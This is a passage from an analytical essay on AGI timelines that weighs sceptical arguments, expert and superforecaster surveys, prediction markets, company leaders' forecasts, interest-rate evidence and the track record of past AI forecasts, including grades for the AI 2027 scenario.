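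Erdil explains this by Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people and translate perhaps a thousand times faster, but in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at long research tasks. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains evolved to do well. (Narayanan, also a sceptic, has called the paradox neither true nor useful.) Erdil concluded that AI would need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced. Assuming that a brain is roughly equal to one H100, he thought the world's chips might have ten times the computing power of all human brains combined by about 2045.

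At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents for some 8 billion people. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach Erdil's mark in early 2035. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year from 2029, as it might because of limits on chip factories, it will get there in 2042. His estimate therefore still looks reasonable to anyone who expects chip production to slow, but the measure is rough. It counts everybody's brain, although only a minority of people do remote work, and it assumes that AI software is no more efficient than the brain.

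Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and his forecasts have moved towards the optimists'. In a discussion with Kokotajlo published in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He put the chance of a runaway improvement in software alone at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo's figure is above 50%. In 2025 Erdil had given something similar about a 10% chance over a decade, so his estimate has risen from about 1% a year to 3–7%. How much of the gap between him and Kokotajlo is justified depends on whether the feedback loop in AI research can sustain itself.

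### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and argue that a technology brings benefits and risks when people use it, some time after its invention. Companies have to turn a model into products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A more capable model does little to speed up these steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

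Their example of how long this can take is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Early figures suggest that AI adoption is also slow. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* (2026) cites a PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes an estimate that only about half of the Fortune 500 have adopted AI. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who still meets very large firms that use no coding agents. A European logistics company blamed German works councils for its own delay in adopting AI.

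Noahpinion replies that adoption tends to come in bursts. Studies of electrification and computerised machine tools found little change until the technology became worth buying for a particular use, and then rapid change in that use. AI that could replace a whole worker might spread faster than AI that needs a worker to supervise it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about impact. In a later guide, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. They could therefore be right even if a laboratory builds AGI in 2029.

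Slow adoption could still delay AGI in two ways. It could leave AI companies with too little revenue to buy chips, and it could limit the workplace experience that AI may need to learn what people do in their jobs. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the second possibility, questioning whether anyone can develop AGI in isolation from the real world. If Patel is right that AI can find better learning methods inside a data centre, only a lack of revenue would cause delay, and revenue is growing fast despite patchy adoption.

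### Missing ingredients

The most sweeping objection is that intelligence requires something language models don't have and can't get from more text. Its supporters disagree about what that is. Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules to reason reliably. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, emphasised knowledge of the physical world. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, because he believed that no text explains this, obvious as it is to people. GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently within months, and GPT-4 did so easily.

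Later predictions of this kind have also done badly. In 2024, just before reasoning models took off, many people thought AI progress was stalling because larger models had stopped bringing large gains. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes an example from 2013, when the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over a task only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Machine learning then removed that need. Forecasts based on what AI can't yet do tend to fail when methods change.

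That record is a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do, but it doesn't show that current methods are enough for AGI. LeCun now expects AGI in "several years", which is compatible with believing that a different kind of system will get there first. Marcus's prediction of no AGI this decade is still open, since the decade has three years left.

Some writers on internet forums go further and put the chance of AGI by the early 2030s near zero, because they think it needs fundamental discoveries that nobody is close to making. The field's history is a rough check on this view. 80,000 Hours estimates that advances as basic as deep learning, or the transformer design behind today's language models, happen about once a decade. The table is based on the assumption that such advances arrive at random.

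| Fundamental advances needed | Chance of at least that many in 2027–2030 | If AI doubles the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 55% |
| Two | 6% | 19% |
| Three | 1% | 5% |

These chances are somewhat generous, because the advances would have to be the right ones and companies would need time to build on them. Even so, justifying a forecast near zero requires two or three missing ingredients, not just one, and confidence that AI won't help much in finding them.

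### Observations that would decide the arguments

Some of these disputes could be settled well before 2030, if people agreed beforehand on what to look for.

| Objection | What would count against it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable work | Managers who don't know who did the work accept AI's months-long, ill-defined projects as often as their staff's | Success on such projects stays flat while AI keeps improving at mathematics and coding |
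| No learning on the job | An AI assistant is much better after six months at a firm, without new training by its developer | Each new skill still requires hundreds of experts to write examples |
| Chips and real-world data | Progress stays fast for a year or more after growth in computing power slows | Progress slows along with chip supply, however many AI researchers are running |
| Slow adoption | Large firms replace whole departments within two or three years of AI being able to do the work | Firms with access to such AI go on hiring for the same jobs |
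| A missing ingredient | A language model passes a test that a critic named in advance | Models still fail that test after another hundredfold increase in training compute |

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2026 that AI will not replace software engineers. They also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

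The first predictions to be tested will be those of Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Claude Fable 5 has already finished *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours using only the images on the screen, about as well as a person, but that game is famous and the internet is full of guides to it. Steam sells thousands of obscure games that a model would have to work out for itself, so being able to beat any of them would be much better evidence that AI can learn something new without many examples. If AI still can't do this by 2028, even Erdil's forecast will have been too optimistic.

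## What experts, forecasters, markets and company leaders expect

Erdil and Kokotajlo look at the same evidence, but their forecasts differ by about a decade. Surveys can show which view is more common among people who work on AI, and whether people with good forecasting records agree with either.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events). In a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, assuming it does, a date of 2050. Overall, their answers put the chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a date of 2047.

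The institute's summary has no figure for 2030. A constant hazard rate that matches the 20% probability by 2039 gives about 7% by the end of 2030. Laplace's rule, which uses no information about current AI except that it isn't AGI, gives 5.3%.

The panel's short-range answers help to explain such a low number. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and gave it a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. That increase is only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take between two and a half and just over three years, compared with four to seven months recently. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months, and the public expected it by 2037. These medians come from separate questions, so it's possible that no single expert holds both views. Still, the experts seem to expect a sharp and almost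 immediate slowdown, and METR's results for 2027 and 2028 will show whether they were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the first wave of questions in 2025, in which panel members forecast what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the "rapid" scenario as the best description of events. The resulting figure, 23%, is often reported as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. titotal, the physicist who criticised the *AI 2027* model, showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this share is not a probability.

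A panelist might give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 95% of the panel to pick that scenario if it happened and 5% to pick it if it didn't. The average share she expects is 32%, but the most likely share is 5%, and she could reasonably report either. The institute corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings stand. The 23% shouldn't be used as a forecast of AGI.

Superforecasters have become much less sceptical about AGI. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, about 30 of them forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. They gave a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050, while the tournament's five AI specialists gave 9% by 2030. Superforecasters' answers in 2026 imply a little over 40% by 2050. That is about double the 2022 estimate, though the comparison is rough because the two questions use different tests for AGI.

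### Two questions to AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Some of them forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Interpolating between those dates gives roughly 15% by 2030.

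Another 774 answers concerned "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for this was 2116. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the later date.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. The order of the questions may partly explain the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine as a judge or a priest may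 well expect full automation later than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

The same gap appears in older surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers, who put the two milestones 45 and 122 years away. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164. Across three surveys, wording has changed the forecast by 69 to 104 years, several times the gap between the median expert's forecast in 2026 and that of the most optimistic company leader.

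Definitions that look similar can also differ greatly in difficulty. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. This difference in timing makes sense, unlike the one between tasks and occupations.

The format of a survey question can change the probabilities people give. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the institute asked about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people wrote a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike and answered in the form "1 in X". Few people have a number in mind before they are asked, so the examples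 influence their answers.

Changes in the answers to the same question over time are more informative than any single date. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the predicted date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Both changes followed the release of ChatGPT.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the experts who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Their answers are evidence against the simplest route to AGI by 2030. The survey didn't ask about dates, so it doesn't show how soon researchers, or AI itself, will find a better route.

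### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. Futures of Intelligence (2026) reports that in February, Metaculus's forecast was February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for "general AI".

The first of these requires a single system to pass a basic Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by typed conversation. It must also resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen. Today's models would easily handle the pronouns and the exam, so the date depends largely on whether someone tests one system on all four tasks. "General AI" requires a system to pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and use a robot to assemble a detailed model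 car from its instructions.

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the site's community gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the same community expected AGI around 2070. The 2033 date partly depends on progress in robotics, since AI could replace most lawyers and programmers and still be too clumsy to build the car.

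TechBullion reports that in January 2026, traders on the betting exchange Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030 at 40%, while traders on another exchange, Polymarket, put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. To settle these bets, someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI executives have already said that it has, so traders are betting on what will count as an announcement as well as on the technology.

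### Company leaders

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made bold statements but few that anyone could score. 80,000 Hours quotes him in January 2025 saying that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in July 2026 saying, "We are, like, in the singularity now." OpenAI's dated targets are more useful. The company announced that it had met its goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The intern carries out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days, while people choose the direction. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

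Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that Anthropic was close to powerful capabilities "in the next 2–3 years". A year later he said that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years "if the exponential continues". In February 2026 he gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, which implies about a two-in-three chance by the end of 2030 if the hazard rate is constant. His own estimate for 2030 is probably higher, since Mowshowitz reports that he expects the geniuses within a few years and thought they might come in 2026.

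Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI training a more powerful successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, his estimates imply a 43% chance (0.3 / 0.7) that it will happen in 2028. He bases his forecast mainly on benchmarks, and on the view that most AI research is unglamorous work such as debugging and adjusting settings, which AI already does well. He grants that AI has not yet produced an idea on the scale of the transformer.

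Hassabis has moved his AGI forecast both earlier and later. In autumn 2024 he thought AGI might be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 he said three to five years. In January 2026 he said five to ten years, but he later moved his estimate earlier, to 2028 or 2029. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

TechBullion reports that Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026, and said at Davos in January that it would come by the end of the year, which is now less than a month away. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

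Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ends the predictions in this year's *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the report doesn't define AGI. Without a definition, Benaich could count the prediction as right or wrong next autumn on the same evidence.

### Greenblatt and Christiano

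Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thought in August 2026 that AI might fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and reach superintelligence in 2032 or 2033, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). He expected automated research to produce four or five years of progress in one year. He gave these dates before METR found a larger speed-up at Anthropic than he had predicted.

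Paul Christiano's timeline is one of the shortest from anyone outside a company's management. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT useful, and until this year he led safety at the US government's main AI agency. He gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling it.

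Christiano didn't give a figure for 2030. A one-in-three chance each year would come to 80% over four years, but his yearly chance might well fall if 2027 passed quietly, because that would suggest AI research is harder to automate than he thinks. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he also says that any figure for the risk of AI takeover is somebody's subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past events to rely on.

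### What interest rates imply

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for a forecast that people back with large sums of money. In January 2023 they argued that if investors expected AGI to transform the world soon, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high.

People save because they expect to value the money later. If they expect AGI to make them far richer, an extra dollar in ten years is worth less to them, so they save less and borrow more. They also have no reason to save if they expect AGI to kill them. Lenders become scarce and interest rates rise in both cases, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AGI goes well.

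A simple version assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The fair price today of a bond that pays $1 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, is then

price = e^(−10ρ) × average of (income now / income in ten years)

where ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later. With ρ at 1% and incomes growing 2% a year, the price is 74 cents, and the bond pays 3% a year. Now add a 30% chance that AGI makes everyone ten times richer within the decade. The average becomes 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.1, the price drops to 55 cents, and the interest rate rises to about 6%. If AGI would instead kill everyone, the last term is zero.

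| Chance of AGI's effects within ten years | Interest rate if AGI makes people ten times richer | Interest rate if AGI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 9.9% |

The rates depend on the assumed impatience and growth, so the differences between rows matter more than their levels. When Chow and his co-authors wrote, long-term real rates in the United States were below 2%. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI of either kind within about 30 years.

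The argument works only if AGI has enormous effects soon after it arrives, and many economists doubt that it would. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the AI industry's specialists were the only group that expected economic growth above 4% a year. In the formula, a 30% chance of 4% growth instead of 2% raises the interest rate by only about half a percentage point, and rates move by that much for many other reasons. Low rates are thus good evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth or extinction, but they don't help much in predicting whether AI will be able to do a lawyer's job in 2030.

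Interest rates also depend on who gains from AGI. If the profits go to a few owners of AI companies while everyone else fears for their wages, most people have a reason to save more, and more saving pushes rates down.

Markets could also be wrong. An investor who expects AGI soon could borrow at today's long-term rates and profit when rates rise, but she may pay interest for years if other investors don't see AGI coming until a few months before it arrives. By then, she may have little time to enjoy the profit or little need for it. Few people who expect AGI soon have enough money to move the government bond market by themselves.

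The economist Tyler Cowen challenges people who predict an AI catastrophe to bet against the stock market. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira answers him on share prices but titles the part about interest rates "Where Cowen Has Me". A rise in rates would not prove that lenders expect AGI soon. Government borrowing varies from year to year, and AI companies are now borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can push up rates even if lenders think AGI is decades away.

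### Why the groups disagree

| Who | When | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| Superforecasters, same panel | Spring 2026 | Same | 40% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
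| AI researchers, same survey | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | February 2026 | Basic Turing test, pronouns, school mathematics, one video game | 50% by February 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | February 2026 | Two-hour Turing test, knowledge, programming, building a model car | 50% by July 2033 |
| Shane Legg | 2025 | Cognitive tasks that most people can do | 50% by 2028 |
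| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | Amount to a "country of geniuses" | 90% by 2036 |
| OpenAI | 2026 | AI research, automatically | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | 2026 | Train a better successor without people | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | August 2026 | All of AI research | 2030 or 2031 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Almost everything, much better than people | 1 in 3 by late 2027, if nobody slows down |

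Averaging the dates in the last column would be meaningless, because several of the earliest are for AI that can do AI research and Christiano's assumes that nobody slows down. But different definitions can't explain why Hassabis expects AGI about two decades sooner than the panel, since his standard is higher than theirs.

Better information explains little of a 20-year difference in forecasts. Employees of AI companies see models some months before the public does, and Anthropic's acceleration became visible through its unreleased models. Seeing a model five months early would, by itself, justify moving a forecast by about five months. It can justify a larger change if the model shows that progress is speeding up, but it would have to reveal a great deal to move a date by 20 years.

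Critics usually attribute forecasts of early AGI to financial interest. A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars benefits when investors believe AGI is near, and Klement suspects the AI specialists in Karger's survey of promoting their own business. How a company invests is some evidence of whether its leaders believe their forecasts, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic invests more cautiously than Amodei's forecasts would justify. The company has a fair defence, since a business growing tenfold a year can go bankrupt if it buys chips for customers who arrive a year late. Financial interest is also a poor explanation for Christiano's forecast. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he speaks for himself and uses his forecast to argue that companies should slow down.

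Selection is harder to rule out. People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, so its builders would expect it sooner than others even if they knew nothing extra. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at two general AI conferences, and were more certain of them. 80,000 Hours observes that the people who know most about the technology seem to have the shortest timelines. This could be because learning about the technology shortens people's timelines, or because people with short timelines are more likely to learn about it.

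The last reason is that most groups change their minds slowly. Over the nine months of rapid progress to spring 2026, the institute's experts raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.9 to 8.1 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.5 to 7.9. Every group that 80,000 Hours reviewed now gives a much earlier date than it did a few years ago, and Metaculus moved its date 37 years earlier in six years. Forecasts shouldn't keep moving in one direction, because a forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now.

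This is a reason to treat the panel's forecast of 2050 as somewhat late. Another is that its members answered before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems and before METR's report on Anthropic. But this doesn't justify automatically moving everyone's forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates back in 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026, and Hassabis did much the same. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had predicted the slowest progress of the expert groups and that company leaders had predicted progress only slightly faster than what occurred, though the comparison covered just 18 months.

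## How accurate earlier forecasts have been

Most forecasters of the past few years have underestimated AI progress, unlike the founders of the field, who greatly overestimated it. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

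*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced many early AI predictions to their original sources and found that later writers had exaggerated some of them. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years, but he added that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as face-to-face services. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article gets simpler facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name.

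Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI by 1992, 32% expected it between 1992 and 2022, and 42% expected it later. The last group may still be right.

Many of the optimists believed that the abilities needed for great chess underlie all human intelligence, so a machine that mastered chess would soon lead to machines that could do everything else. The research produced very good chess programs, but they did not lead to general intelligence. Forecasters who expect AGI within months of AI automating AI research make a similar inference from one skill to all the others, although today's models, unlike chess programs, already do many kinds of work.

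### The prediction that AI is 20 years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and about a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check came within five years of the predictor's expected death.

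Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from misreading a spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they read as "expert" showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. AI Impacts says published dates probably also lean early, because optimists are more likely to become experts and to have their predictions published.

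A consistent forecaster could also produce the 20-year pattern, which people often cite as proof that forecasters are guessing. Someone who gives AGI a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median date 20 years ahead. The pattern is still a reason to distrust a date supported by little other evidence, and the forecasts that fit it now are the cautious ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the experts' date was 24 years away and the superforecasters' was 21.

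Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why experts do badly has held up better than their comparison. Experts judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, but AGI forecasters have never had that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only steady effort, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new insight. Their example of work needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude have now proved it. If AI can supply insights as well as effort, the time insights took in the past is a poor guide to the next few years.

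### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasters do get feedback on smaller questions. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded an older survey in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. He judged their predictions about right overall. Later forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, and the institute has scored the first 38 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 25% and superforecasters 10%. Experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3% to one of these results, AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

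Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a formula that extended each trend.

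Experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If better language models caused all four, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1. The difference matters because the same experts gave AGI by 2030 a 9% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 1%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a different group of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. For the end of 2025, their median forecasts were almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The group predicted about half the revenue that AI companies earned, partly because the survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans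 to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

Todd scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress to October 2026. The table combines his results with Epoch's.

| Question | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Epoch's 421 respondents | 40% | 41% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | Epoch's 421 respondents | 62% | 82% |
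| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch's 421 respondents | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
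| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prizes | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. His only possible overestimate is his forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026. In his ranking, the public and superforecasters underestimated progress equally, and AI experts came closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on total output or employment by now.

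Todd attributes his misses partly to having treated each percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step. But going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because in both cases the ratio of right answers to wrong ones roughly doubles.

That correction alone would not have made Todd's FrontierMath forecast accurate. The best score rose from 24% to 41% during 2025, so the ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubled about once. It then doubled four and a half times in the first nine months of 2026. Extending the 2025 trend in that ratio would have given a score of about 55% by September, well above Todd's figure but far below the actual score.

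### Grading *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo made one unusually good forecast before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published an account of how AI would develop up to 2026, and most of it was correct, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He expected American limits on chip exports in 2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. The review is a friendly one, because its author helped write *AI 2027*, and the forecast became famous because it came true.

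*AI 2027* makes enough numerical predictions for its authors to check its accuracy. For each prediction, they calculate a pace multiplier, which is how fast events have moved compared with the scenario. A multiplier of 0.75 means that the world has progressed as far in 12 months as the scenario did in nine. For example, a leading AI company in the scenario is worth $500 billion two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, so the multiplier is about a third.

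Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, were far behind, rising from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. By then, revenue was well ahead of the scenario, in which the top company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

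The overall figure depends on what is counted and how it is averaged. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing slightly faster than in the authors' central model, but only two-thirds as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained a mistake. In August they dropped the old predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, so part of the rise from 65% may come from grading a different set of predictions.

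At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

These grades mostly cover the less controversial part of the scenario. Its boldest claim is that AI will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within about a year. There was no good evidence on that claim until METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from the report that the speedup in progress from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This is a single estimate from one company, with a wide margin of error.

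### The authors' changing dates

The dates of the scenario's two main forecasters moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. "AGI" in the table means TED-AI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 | |
| July 2025 | | AGI in 2033 | Errors in their model, and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down |
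| End of 2025 | AGI at the end of 2030, AC in late 2029 | AGI at the start of 2035, AC in mid-2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC about as much earlier | Faster recent progress, especially Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Estimates based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

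A sceptic could conclude that the group changes its forecasts in reaction to the news. Each change of direction came soon after a striking result, and Lifland's date for SAR moved by about three years between August and November.

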